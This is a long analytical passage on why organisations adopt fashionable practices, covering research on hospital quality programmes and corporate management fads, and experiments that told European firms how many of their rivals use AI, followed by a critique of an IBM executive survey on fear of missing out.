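Pressure from the accreditor may be the hardest explanation to rule out. A hospital that adopted the standard version of total quality management because it expected inspectors to look for it was obeying a powerful outsider, not imitating other hospitals. Tolbert and Zucker could separate cities under a state mandate from cities that were free to choose, but most American hospitals answered to the same national accreditor, so there was no comparable group outside its influence.

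The hospital study is therefore good evidence that late adopters conformed more, but weaker evidence that they did so by copying. The efficiency result makes the study stronger than a test of adoption dates alone, because falling costs and selection do not obviously predict that the standard version would perform worse.

### Whether the programmes worked

TQM might still have worked for the hospitals that carried it out, even if many adopted it for appearances. Alexander and colleagues tested this with a 1997 survey mailed to the chief executives of all 6,150 US hospitals, and analysed 1,784 community hospitals.

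The researchers measured a programme's reach by the number of departments involved and the shares of staff, managers and doctors who took part in improvement teams. They also measured how intensively hospitals used its methods, such as statistical tools and clinical guidelines (standard directions for treating a condition). They then compared these measures with each hospital's cash flow and cost per case.

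A simple comparison could mislead, because a prosperous hospital may have innovative managers who would adopt such a programme anyway. Alexander and colleagues therefore first predicted each hospital's quality activity from other variables, then related the predicted activity to its finances. This removes the bias only if the variables that make the prediction possible do not affect finances in some other way, which is difficult to guarantee.

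They concluded that hospitals that carry out quality improvement effectively can reasonably expect better financial and cost performance, or at least no harm from the investment. The analysis covered fewer than a third of the hospitals surveyed, and those with active programmes may have been more willing to reply. Still, this modest conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that TQM was useless.

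This result can be consistent with the finding that the standard version was associated with lower efficiency, because the two studies measured different things. A hospital can carry out an unusual programme thoroughly or barely use the standard one. Alexander and colleagues argued that hospitals should take apart prepackaged programmes and use the parts that suit them, much as the early adopters in the 1997 study had done.

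Poor implementation was a common complaint. In *Partial Quality Management*, Kolesar (1995) described a serious gap between what organisations professed and what they did, and feared it threatened the whole quality movement in the United States. In *Why Does the Quality of Health Care Continue to Lag?*, Nembhard, Alexander and colleagues asked why care had improved so slowly even though hospitals had widely adopted practices that should improve it. They identified a primary cause as staff using those practices inconsistently or improperly.

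Poor implementation can also distort what later adopters learn. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* summarises a 1998 study in which Mark Zbaracki interviewed people in several organisations about the programme. He found that managers built their own programmes on other organisations' success stories, then gave similarly favourable accounts of their own experience. The evidence itself became too favourable as it passed from one organisation to the next, which does not happen in the cascade model.

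### The same test for AI

A researcher could apply the two-stage test to law firms that buy AI systems. The relevant characteristics might include how many contracts a firm reviews, how much of its work is repetitive and whether its old files are digital. If these predicted adoption well in the first years and poorly later, conformity would be one possible explanation. But the rival explanations are stronger than they were for hospitals, because AI models have improved quickly and the cost of a given level of ability has fallen. A system once worth buying only for the largest firms could become worth buying for nearly all of them within a few years.

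How firms set up their AI systems would probably be more informative than when they adopted them. Some firms connect a system to their own documents, rewrite the supplier's standard instructions and test it on past cases before lawyers rely on it. Others use the default settings. If late adopters kept the defaults even when their work differed from a typical customer's, this would resemble what happened in hospitals.

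It could still mean that the defaults had become very good. A researcher could test this by comparing firms that do similar work and bought the system at about the same time, some using the default settings and some using their own. If the firms with their own settings did clearly better, quality would be a poor explanation for the defaults' popularity. It would also help to analyse separately the firms whose clients or insurers require them to use AI, as Tolbert and Zucker did for cities under a state mandate.

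Customisation reduces some shared risks more than others. Two law firms that give their AI systems different instructions and check the output differently may catch different errors, but if both systems run on the same foundation model, both stop when that model becomes unavailable. A firm that bought its system for appearances and rarely uses it would lose very little in an outage, though it still counts in the adoption figures.

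## Fashionable management techniques in large companies

The body that accredited American hospitals encouraged them to adopt quality programmes. Many large industrial companies took up the same programmes at about the same time, although they had no accreditor. They are therefore a better guide to what a firm, or the person running it, gains from following a trend when nobody requires it.

### The suppliers of management fashions

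In most models of copying, firms watch one another, but in practice a manager may first hear of a new technique from someone who promotes it for a living. Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) questioned the usual assumption that organisations adopt innovations that make them more efficient and reject the rest. A powerful outsider may impose a technique, consultants may promote it, or organisations may copy each other. Abrahamson argued that inefficient innovations can spread alongside efficient ones.

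In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) concentrated on the promoters, whom he called fashion setters: consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press. He defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by fashion setters, that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. Shareholders, employees and others expect managers to use efficient methods, and expect those methods to keep improving. Since it is often unclear which methods are efficient, managers need to be seen using ones that other people believe are efficient. No technique can stay at the forefront for long, because management would then seem to have stopped progressing.

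Abrahamson divided the supply of management fashions into four stages, adapting research on publishing, music and film. First, someone, often a practising manager, creates or rediscovers a technique. Fashion setters then select the techniques they expect managers to want, make a case for each one, and spread it through magazines, books and courses.

Advocates of a technique have to persuade managers that they have a serious problem and that the technique is the best way to solve it. Their evidence can be anything from a few successful companies to a well-tested theory. Advocates of *quality circles*, in which groups of workers meet to find ways of improving quality, argued that American firms should use them because Japanese firms had done so during Japan's economic miracle. This argument was weak because it left out any Japanese firms that used them and did badly. But job enrichment, which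 had solid research behind it, was also fashionable, so fashion is a poor guide to whether a technique works.

When foreign competitors take a company's customers, its managers have a good reason to look for new methods, so Abrahamson did not think they were merely gullible. Some readers objected to the claim that psychology influenced which techniques became popular, while others were delighted to see consultants exposed. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) replied that both groups had missed the point that fashions should be taken seriously because they are not only psychological.

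Fashion setters, such as consultancies, can also be a shared cause of adoption. If one consultancy gives fifty companies the same advice, their choices will cluster even if none of them imitates another. Advice and imitation are hard to separate, because a consultant's sales pitch often includes a list of companies that have already bought the same advice.

Imitation may also explain why fashions keep changing. Managers of highly regarded companies adopt a new technique partly to set their companies apart. Less well-regarded companies then copy them, so the leaders need a newer technique. Abrahamson offered this as a proposition for others to test.

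### What followers gained

In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies to find out whether companies benefited from popular management techniques. They searched newspapers and magazines for articles that mentioned a company together with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They measured *exposure* as the number of such articles, adjusted for the company's size, and *focus* as their share of all articles about the company, which a publicity department would find harder to inflate. The average focus was 2%.

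A third measure, taken from earlier research by George Easton and a colleague, recorded whether a company had actually carried out total quality management. Easton, a former examiner for a national quality award, interviewed senior managers at 176 companies that seemed to have such programmes, and the researchers rejected 53 because their efforts were inadequate. Of the 100 companies that Staw and Epstein studied, 36 had passed this check.

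The popular techniques did not visibly improve financial performance, which Staw and Epstein measured by combining returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies with a higher focus in 1994 performed somewhat worse in 1995, but this difference disappeared when the researchers looked at changes over three, four and five years. The study detected no difference in performance between companies that had carried out total quality management and the others.

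However, a sample of 100 companies could easily miss a real benefit. The best estimate for total quality management was a gain of 0.16 points between 1991 and 1995, on a scale where the standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) was 0.94. Given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.5, and a gain of 0.5 would be large. Staw and Epstein also pointed out that a technique might reduce defects in one factory without changing a huge company's profits. And if all the companies in an industry improve their products at once, customers may get most of the benefit.

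The effect on reputation was clearer. *Fortune* magazine regularly asked thousands of executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate large companies in the industries they knew. The average score in the sample was 6.67. Between 1991 and 1995, companies that had carried out total quality management gained about 0.35 points, or about 40% of a standard deviation, compared with others of similar size, performance and earlier reputation.

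Press coverage and the actual use of total quality management each helped a company's reputation, independently of the other. Companies associated with popular techniques scored higher for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness or use of assets. The raters seem to have been most generous where their opinions were hardest to check. Financial analysts, whose job is to predict earnings, responded in much the same way as executives.

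Chief executives whose companies the press linked with popular techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for company size, performance and several other influences on pay. Long-term pay, such as shares and options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggested that long-term pay usually depends on performance targets, whereas a bonus can reflect the board's confidence in its chief executive.

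These results show that an executive can have a personal reason to adopt a popular technique even if the company earns nothing from it. Reputational herding protects managers whose projects fail, but here the executive was paid more without any visible success or failure. Staw and Epstein said they could not tell whether executives adopted the techniques to get these rewards. Talent might also explain the results, because a talented chief executive might introduce new methods, impress analysts and negotiate a higher salary, and the controls would not fully rule this out.

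### Fashionable information technology

Wang (2010) ran a similar test on information technology, using press coverage and annual technology budgets for 109 large companies over a decade. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* lists the eight technologies involved, including e-commerce, customer relationship management and enterprise resource planning (software that brings together a company's accounts, stock and orders).

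The results based on press coverage agree with Staw and Epstein's. Companies that the press associated with a fashionable technology did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term. Their reputations improved even if they had not invested in the technology.

Companies that did spend money on fashionable technology also had better reputations and higher executive pay. They performed worse in the short run but better in the long run, whereas Staw and Epstein had found no lasting change in performance in either direction.

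One likely reason is that, as with the hospital programmes, the costs come before the benefits. Wang's budget data also distinguished large investments from small ones, while Staw and Epstein's measure recorded only whether a technique had been implemented. Or the technologies may have been more useful than the management techniques. Healthier companies may also have been able to afford to keep spending, which would make the long-run effect look better than it was.

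Wang's result suggests that a company could buy a system partly for appearances, lose money on it for a few years and still end up better off. Poor early returns on a fashionable technology are therefore weak evidence that firms were foolish to buy it.

### How fashions end

Quality circles went in and out of fashion within a decade. Abrahamson cites a survey in which nearly a third of US organisations with more than 500 employees said they had adopted them between 1980 and 1982. Another estimate put adoption among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at 90%. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted quality circles had abandoned them by 1987.

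Press coverage rose and fell in the same way. The number of articles on quality circles grew quickly in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its original level by 1986. The printed proceedings of the quality circle association's annual meetings also grew thicker and then thinner.

Quality circles look like a clear management fad, although some companies may have dropped the name more readily than the practice. Abrahamson regarded them as a forerunner of total quality management, which also relied on teams of employees. A company that replaced one with the other could be counted as having abandoned quality circles even though its workers still held similar meetings.

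*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson and Fairchild, 1999) examined how writing about a management technique changed as the technique rose and fell in popularity. The writing was emotional and enthusiastic during the rise, then more reasoned and more qualified during the decline. A manager who read up on quality circles at their peak would therefore have found plenty of articles but little careful analysis. The careful analysis came after most companies had decided whether to adopt them.

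Abrahamson and Fairchild also found that some fashions lasted longer than others partly because their promoters started and stopped promoting them at different times. So companies may abandon a technique because consultants and journalists have moved on to another, even if nobody has shown that it failed.

Disappointment is easier to measure among stock analysts, who choose which companies to cover and then forecast their profits. Rao, Greve and Davis (2001) found in *Fool's Gold* that analysts often began covering a company because other analysts had recently done so. These followers tended to overestimate the company's profits and were more likely to drop it later.

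Analysts' forecasts are on record, so researchers can compare them with the company's later profits. No similar record exists of what managers expected from quality circles. Good news about a company could still explain part of the pattern, since it might both attract analysts and make them too optimistic. An analyst can also stop covering a company with little difficulty, which makes this kind of mistake unusually easy to reverse.

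### Waves of adoption without any real benefit

*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models companies that imitate their most successful peers when they believe they are failing. In the model, such imitation was enough to produce waves of adoption and abandonment, even when the innovations were worthless.

A much simpler version than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that companies' results are pure luck, that each company uses one technique at a time, and that 5% use a particular technique that does nothing. Every year, the unluckiest fifth of companies drop their technique and adopt the one used by that year's best performer. The share of companies using the worthless technique then changes as follows:

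next year's share = 0.8 × this year's share, plus 0.2 if the best performer uses it.

There is a 5% chance that the best performer happens to use the technique. If it does, the technique's share jumps from 5% to 24%. The following year there is a 24% chance that the new best performer also uses it, which would raise its share to 39%. If instead the best performers in the next four years all use something else, its share falls from 24% to about 10%. On average the technique's share doesn't change, because small declines in most years offset the occasional jump. But a researcher who looked only at techniques that became popular would see a series of fads.

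The waves are large because all the disappointed companies copy the same highly successful company. If each disappointed company in a group of 1,000 instead copied a successful company chosen separately at random, about ten companies would adopt the worthless technique each year and about ten would drop it, so the share using it would barely change. Business magazines could make fads larger by all profiling the same few winners.

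Strang and Macy found that fads were most robust when innovations had modest benefits. This is probably because a slightly useful technique is more common among successful firms, while many of its users still do badly enough to give it up. If the benefit were large, few users would be disappointed.

Unlike firms in a simple information cascade, these companies do see results, but only those of the best performers. Looking at the worst performers too would solve this problem. When 24% of companies use the worthless technique, about 24% of both the best and the worst performers use it, so comparing the two groups would show that it made no difference.

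*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) checked the model against reports from managers on benchmarking teams, which companies set up to study how other firms work. As in the model, these teams started from a problem and relied heavily on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so Strang and Still revised the model to make firms copy a corporate elite. A company can keep its prestige through several bad years, so prestige is probably an even less reliable guide to what works.

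Consultants can prolong the cycle without planning it. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, a later paper by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, models consultants who are no cleverer than their clients. Both groups copy their most successful peers. In the model, a popular technique attracts low-quality consultants, whose poor work undermines it. The better consultants then leave for less crowded techniques, which starts the next wave. The resulting cycles are similar to those in Abrahamson's account, but they require much less foresight than his fashion setters, who compete to sense and shape what managers want.

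### How far the comparison with AI goes

The rewards for appearing modern probably carry over to AI. A board member or an analyst who cannot judge the quality of an AI project can still see that the company has one, and announcing a project is much easier than making it work. But neither Staw and Epstein nor Wang studied AI, and the rewards may shrink once nearly every company can claim to use it. Even where the rewards exist, we cannot infer from them why executives buy AI. Finding that out would take surveys and company filings.

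Selective reporting of successes carries over more clearly from management techniques to AI systems. Companies that sell AI systems publish case studies of satisfied customers, while customers that cancel their contracts have little reason to publicize it. A manager who reads fifty of these case studies learns that the system can work, but would need results from all customers, or at least a random sample, to learn how often it fails.

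Unlike past management techniques, AI keeps becoming more capable. A quality circle in 1987 could do roughly what one could do in 1980, but a company that bought an AI system for show may find two years later that an updated version is useful. A company that rejected the system for good reasons after a careful trial may now be relying on an outdated result. Some management techniques come back into fashion. The number of articles about employee share ownership, for example, rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986. But a company that returns to AI may be buying something much better than what it gave up.

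Falling use is hard to interpret. If many companies drop their AI systems, they may have followed a fad, or they may have tried the technology slightly too early. Continued use is also hard to interpret, because a system bought for bad reasons can later become worth keeping.

AI can also be harder to remove than a management technique. A company could end its quality circles by no longer holding the meetings, but it may take months to replace an AI system that reads insurance claims, updates records and does the work of employees who have since left. Enterprise resource planning is a closer precedent, because a company that runs its accounts and orders through one system cannot easily switch it off. Fads in management techniques ended fairly easily once companies lost interest, but if companies copy each other in using AI for essential work, a mistake may take much longer to undo.

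This does not apply to every use of AI. A company can let the contract for a chat assistant lapse if few employees use it. Replacing the model inside a product may also be much easier than going back to doing the work without AI, so a company can depend heavily on AI without depending on one supplier.

Quality circles are a poor guide to the damage a shared AI failure could do, because a badly run circle at one company could not stop work at another. The total harm was roughly the sum of the harm at each company. Application service providers, one of Wang's eight technologies, are a closer comparison. They ran software on their own computers for many customers, so a breakdown at one provider could interrupt all of its customers at once.

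## Experiments that told European firms how many rivals use AI

Nobody can say how many companies adopted quality circles because they heard that competitors had, since no experiment randomly chose which managers would hear it. Economists ran three such experiments on AI between June 2024 and the end of 2025. They told randomly selected European firms how common AI was among similar firms, then compared their answers with those of firms that were told nothing.

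Italian firms that were told how many rivals use AI planned to use more robots but not clearly more AI, while informed firms in a group of twelve countries planned to spend more of their investment budgets on AI. In Germany, some of the informed firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

### Robots but not AI in Italy

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment added to the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions in early 2025. Each firm first estimated what share of companies of its size and sector, described in the survey as "potentially your competitors", currently used robots or AI. It chose one of ten bands, from below 10% to above 90%.

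Half the firms, chosen at random, then read the actual share, which the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey. A small trading company read that it was 17%, and a large engineering company read that it was 59%. All the firms then predicted the share for 2027 and said whether they planned to use robots, generative AI or predictive AI (which makes forecasts instead of text or images) by that year.

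Most firms thought these technologies were much rarer than they were. Among firms that received no figures, the average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low. Reading the true figure raised the share of rivals that firms expected to use the technologies in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2, both well within the margin of error. But that margin is wide enough to be compatible with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so the true effect on AI plans could be about as large as the effect on robot plans.

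The firms that had most underestimated how many rivals used a technology would be expected to react most, and for robots they apparently did. In the half of the sample with the largest errors, plans to use robots rose by 11.2 points, while plans to use either kind of AI rose by less than two.

Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker response on AI. About half the firms already planned to use it, which left less room for an increase. Most firms with AI were also only experimenting with it, so a rival's use of AI may have seemed less urgent than a rival's use of robots.

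The figure that firms read may explain the result equally well, because it combined AI with robots. If an engineering company read that 59% of similar firms used AI or robots, it could reasonably have thought mainly of robots. The figure was also a year old, and the share of Italian firms using AI had since doubled from about 14% to 28%. The firms therefore learned rather little about how many rivals used AI, so the result is weak evidence that they would ignore such news.

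Most firms filled in the survey online or on a downloaded form, so they could go back and change their guess after reading the true figure. Some evidently did, because an unusually large number of guesses in the informed group were exactly right. The researchers therefore predicted each firm's original guess from its characteristics, based on the guesses of uninformed firms. The comparison between large and small errors depends on these predictions, unlike the 6.7-point effect on robots.

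Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more of their rivals to adopt AI were more likely to plan to use it themselves. This correlation alone does not show imitation, because firms in a business where AI is useful may simply expect everyone in it, themselves included, to use AI. This is an example of Manski's reflection problem. When the researchers raised the expectations of randomly chosen firms, those firms' plans to use AI did not clearly increase.

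### Larger AI budgets in twelve countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without borders*, asked only about AI and distinguished domestic rivals from foreign ones. They used a survey that the European Central Bank runs with the European Commission. The 3,316 firms in their analysis came from twelve euro-area countries, and more than half had fewer than 15 employees. A senior executive usually answered by telephone.

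The interviewer asked executives what percentage of firms of similar size in their sector they thought had invested in AI technologies by June 2025. Executives gave one answer for their own country and one for Germany, France and Italy together. The interviewer then told a random half of them the two true percentages. All the executives then predicted what share of these firms would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what percentage of their own firm's total investment would go to AI.

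Firms' guesses were on average about 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for the three large countries. Hearing the figures raised the expected share of domestic rivals investing in AI from 23.6% to 27.9%, and that of foreign rivals from 28.2% to 31.5%. The registered plan for the experiment, *Innovation Across Borders*, had predicted that firms with low guesses would revise them upward.

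Informed firms, which heard two numbers over the telephone, planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. Their share was more than a fifth higher, a large difference for so little information.

Firms didn't simply accept what they heard. Baumann and colleagues model the revision as a weighted average:

revised belief = 0.35 × the figure heard + 0.65 × the firm's own guess.

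A firm that guessed 16% and was told 30% would therefore raise its estimate to about 21%. Firms had reason to be somewhat cautious, because the researchers calculated a separate figure for each combination of country, sector and firm size, using 56 firms on average and only three in one case. In the Italian experiment, firms gave the figure they were told a weight of 0.26.

### How the two-stage estimate works

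The difference between 10.13% and 8.33% is the effect of hearing both figures at once. Baumann and colleagues used *two-stage least squares* to find out whether firms responded to rivals at home or abroad. This method relies on the same kind of news affecting firms differently, because a firm that guessed far too low learns a lot from it while a firm that guessed correctly learns nothing.

The first stage measures how much the news changed a firm's expectations, given how wrong its guesses were. The second stage relates the firm's plans only to that change, because other differences in expectations could have many causes.

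The published estimates imply the following average effects of hearing the figures, in percentage points:

| The firm's earlier guess | Expected share of domestic rivals | Expected share of foreign rivals | Firm's own planned AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points too low for domestic rivals, right for foreign ones | +2.59 | +0.36 | +1.40 |
| Right for domestic rivals, 10 points too low for foreign ones | +1.54 | +4.34 | −0.09 |

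Let *d* be the change in a firm's planned AI share for each extra point of expected domestic investment, and *f* the same for foreign investment. The two rows then give two equations:

2.59*d* + 0.36*f* = 1.40

1.54*d* + 4.34*f* = −0.09

The solution is *d* = 0.57 and *f* = −0.22. If a firm expects one more domestic rival in a hundred to invest in AI, it plans to put another 0.57% of its total investment into AI. The margin of error runs from about 0.24% to 0.90%. The foreign estimate is not statistically different from zero, and the data rule out a foreign effect nearly as large as the domestic one.

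Hearing the figures raised domestic expectations by 4.3 points and foreign ones by 3.3. The predicted average effect is therefore 0.57 × 4.3 − 0.22 × 3.3, or about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 points that the researchers observed.

The method assumes that firms with worse guesses reacted more strongly only because their guesses were worse. If poorly informed firms are also more easily influenced, or have more room to increase their AI spending, the estimate will be wrong. The estimate also gives most weight to the firms whose expectations changed most, so it may not apply to firms that follow their rivals closely and already knew the figures.

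### Why 0.57 is not a multiplier

If this number were the fraction *b* in Manski's linear model, copying would multiply adoption by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about 2.3.

That calculation would be wrong because *b* relates the share of firms that adopt to one firm's probability of adopting, whereas the estimate of 0.57 relates the share of firms that invest to the share of one firm's budget that goes to AI. If a firm raised AI from 8% to 10% of its investment, the share of firms that invest would not change, so its rivals would have no reason to respond again.

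The estimate also cannot hold for large changes. By the same arithmetic, a firm that came to expect every domestic rival to invest in AI would put 52% of its own total investment into AI, which few firms would do.

Calculating a multiplier requires an estimate of the effect on whether a firm invests in AI at all. Baumann and colleagues also estimated this effect, at 0.54, but the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.3. That range includes no imitation at all, as well as values above 1, which would mean that each round of adoption sets off a larger one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of AI's spread is due to imitation.

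This also makes the Italian and twelve-country results easier to reconcile. The Italian survey measured whether firms would use AI, while the main twelve-country result is about the share of investment they would devote to it. Neither experiment found a clear effect on the decision to adopt.

Most of the response in the twelve countries came from firms that already used AI. Among these 2,311 firms, every 10 points by which a firm had underestimated the share of its domestic rivals using AI added about 1.8 points to the effect of the news on its planned AI share. Among the 1,005 firms that didn't use AI, the same error added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

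Those non-users also barely changed their expectations about domestic rivals when they heard the domestic figure. They may have disbelieved it or thought it irrelevant to their kind of business, so the result doesn't show how they would act if they were convinced that their rivals were adopting AI. But the evidence that firms expand their use of AI when rivals invest is stronger than the evidence that they start using it because of rivals.

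### What German firms did a year later

Stating a plan doesn't commit a firm to anything, so an executive who has just heard that competitors are ahead may give a higher number because it seems like the right answer, then forget about it. If this were the whole explanation, the foreign figure should also have raised plans, and Italian firms should have reported higher plans for AI as well as for robots.

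It is better to check what firms actually do. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration of the Italian experiment, includes a plan to ask some of the firms a year later whether they had adopted AI. The researchers also hope to use tax and customs records, which could show whether informed firms had bought from robot makers.

A German experiment has followed firms over time. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), its registered plan, called for about 6,000 firms in three equal groups. One group received no information, another heard about recent studies in which generative AI had substantially improved productivity, and the third heard how many firms in its own industry used AI, according to a survey from the previous year.

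*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) found that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity, but just as uncertain about that potential as before. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

The effect of learning how many rivals use AI may depend on whether the respondent has the authority to buy it. A managing director who learns from a survey that half the industry uses AI can act on that directly, while a head of accounts would have to tell someone who can. Respondents' lack of authority may also have weakened the Italian results, because the Bank of Italy's survey does not record who answered, and only 53% of firms said that a manager, or someone working closely with one, had helped.

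However, respondents with high authority are probably more common in small firms, where the owner may answer the survey, and small firms can often change their plans faster. A result for one subgroup is also less reliable than one for all firms, because a researcher who tests enough subgroups will find an effect in some by chance.

The German result is the best evidence so far that giving firms this kind of information changes whether they actually adopt AI. But only part of it concerns imitation, because only the third group learned what other firms had done. Firms that adopted AI after hearing about productivity studies were responding to evidence about the technology.

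### Learning from rivals or fear of them

Firms that reacted to the news may have been learning from their rivals or afraid of losing customers to them. Learning is the more likely of the two to spread a bad product.

Menkhoff found that German firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it, as they would if they expected tougher competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. This makes sense if they took the figures as a sign that AI was worth having and that they could have it too, rather than as a threat.

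The other two experiments tried to separate the motives by comparing different kinds of firms. A monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but would have no rival to fear. If fear of rivals is the main motive, the response should be strongest where many firms compete.

The results from the twelve countries appear to agree, but none of the differences between groups of firms is larger than its margin of error. In markets where sales were spread over many firms, each extra point of expected domestic investment raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.80 points, compared with 0.42 where a few firms dominated. The estimates were also higher for firms with low sales, firms that exported little and firms in sectors with little foreign trade.

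The comparison by market is even weaker than it looks. For every 10 points by which a firm had underestimated AI use among its domestic rivals, the news raised its planned AI share by about 1.4 points in both kinds of market. The method in effect divides the change in plans by the change in expectations, so the estimate is higher in the competitive markets, where firms changed their expectations only about half as much. The result is unreliable when the change in expectations is small and uncertain, a problem statisticians call a *weak instrument*. By a common rule of thumb, the test score should be at least 10, but it was 2.6 for the competitive markets. Baumann and colleagues advise caution.

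In Italy, the estimated effect was instead larger in concentrated markets. Each extra percentage point of expected adoption by rivals raised a firm's probability of planning to use robots by 0.73 percentage points in those markets and 0.57 in competitive ones. Instruments were strong in both groups, but the difference was again too small to distinguish from chance. Cullen and colleagues concluded that fear of rivals is unlikely to be the only motive, since firms responded even where competition was limited.

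The contrast between domestic and foreign rivals may be more informative. Many of the same AI products are on sale in Belgium and Germany, so a Belgian firm should be able to learn something from German firms that use them, but a German firm with no Belgian customers poses little threat to it. The lack of any response to foreign investment is therefore some evidence that firms respond to domestic rivals because of competition rather than learning. But the Belgian firm may also learn little from German firms if it thinks their experience doesn't apply to its own language, laws or customers.

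Many of the "rivals" in the experiment did not compete with each other. The researchers divided firms into four broad sectors and two sizes, so a small restaurant and a small law firm in the same country would have heard the same figure for services, even though neither could take the other's customers. If such firms responded anyway, learning or a wish not to seem behind is a better explanation than competition. The experiments did not test that wish separately, although it could matter to a manager who worries about reputation.

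The firms received accurate figures on how many rivals used AI, and most had been badly misinformed before, so a strong response to rivals is not evidence of a mistake.

These figures showed how many firms had adopted AI, but not whether it had helped them. Both research teams suggest that governments could run campaigns telling firms how many of their peers have adopted AI. Such campaigns would probably increase investment, but they would do little to help a firm judge whether AI suits its work. The productivity studies in the German experiment were more relevant to that decision, and results from similar firms, including failures, would be more useful still.

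### Firms think few of their rivals use AI

About 80% of firms in the euro-area survey underestimated how many similar firms used AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Larger firms underestimated it more than smaller ones, and firms in digital sectors estimated it more accurately. Popular accounts, by contrast, often describe firms as adopting AI because they believe everyone else is already using it.

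The size of the error is less certain than its direction. For the twelve countries, Baumann and colleagues give an average of 14 points in their main analysis and more than 20 in their summary, while Cyprus Mail reported 18. Some of the error may come from different ideas of what counts as using AI. An executive who doesn't count rivals' trial subscriptions could give a low estimate without being badly informed. The Bank of Italy's survey, which included firms that were only experimenting, put AI use in Italy at about 28% in 2025, while a European Union survey that also covered smaller firms put it at 8.2%.

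Even so, these data contain little evidence that firms overestimate how many rivals use AI. If firms invest more when they expect more rivals to invest, their errors have probably slowed the spread of AI.

The plans of the uninformed Italian firms are even harder to explain as following the majority. About half planned to use generative AI by 2027, and about half planned to use predictive AI. Yet the uninformed firms expected, on average, that only 19% of similar firms would be using AI or robots by then. Many of them evidently had a reason to adopt AI other than believing that most of their rivals would.

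Firms may still imitate others even if they underestimate how many rivals use AI. A cascade can start after two purchases, a firm may copy one famous company, and a manager can fear missing out on a technology that few competitors have. In all twelve countries, firms believed that AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, although the average for those three countries was 25%, slightly below the 29% average for the other nine. Firms apparently overrate the lead of prominent economies, and they might do the same with prominent companies. But the experiments provide no evidence that such beliefs cause investment, since firms did not change their plans after receiving information about the three large countries.

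### Which supplier firms would choose

None of the three experiments tested whether firms copy each other's choice of supplier. A firm that raises its planned AI share from 8% to 10% might buy the same assistant as its rivals, hire a local developer or train its staff to use what it already has. The response to domestic rivals suggests that firms in one country may increase their AI spending at about the same time, though possibly on unrelated systems.

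A similar experiment could test this directly. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group of firms how many of their rivals use AI, and a second group the same figure and the name of the most popular product. A year later, they could check which products the firms had bought. If both groups spent about the same on AI but the second bought the named product more often, the product's popularity would have affected which supplier firms chose, separately from whether they adopted AI.

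## What surveys, filings and job advertisements show about AI adoption

The experiments on European firms don't settle how much of AI's spread is due to imitation. Yet journalists often attribute business spending on AI to fear of missing out (FOMO). Their evidence is mostly surveys of executives and what companies tell investors. Researchers have also looked for copying in job advertisements and employees' skills.

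### What chief executives told IBM

The best-known figure comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives and other top leaders in early 2025. Of these, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO* (Mousicos, 2025) presented this as a finding about most AI spending.

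That headline doesn't follow from the survey. The statement isn't limited to AI, and the figure is a share of executives rather than of spending. If 100 companies had equal AI budgets and 64 of them each spent 5% on things they didn't yet understand, that would be about 3% of the total. Fear of falling behind also differs from copying, since a company can worry that a rival will be the first to adopt a technology.

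IBM's report prints the questions behind several of its charts but not behind this figure, so it is unclear whether the executives were shown a statement and asked if they agreed, or picked it from a list of reasons. Asking for agreement would inflate the number, because people tend to agree with statements they are shown.

Other answers in the survey suggest more caution. Only 37% of the executives thought it was better to be fast and wrong than right and slow when adopting technology, and 65% said they chose uses of AI based on return on investment. But executives like to appear prudent, so these answers may be no more reliable than the 64% figure.

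IBM (2025) also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and that 16% had spread across the whole company. These figures could result from thoughtless buying or from careful evaluation, since a company that tests six ideas and keeps only the best one would have a similar record. The two figures alone do not show how many of the other projects had failed and how many were unfinished. In the same survey, 60% of executives said they were still piloting generative AI.

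IBM sells AI systems and advice on using them. Its vice chairman writes in the report's foreword that leaders who don't use AI and their own data are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". A later chapter tells leaders to ignore the fear of missing out and concentrate on returns. Both messages suit IBM's business, because worried executives have a reason to buy AI and disappointed ones have a reason to pay for help. This commercial interest may have influenced which questions IBM asked and which answers it publicised, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

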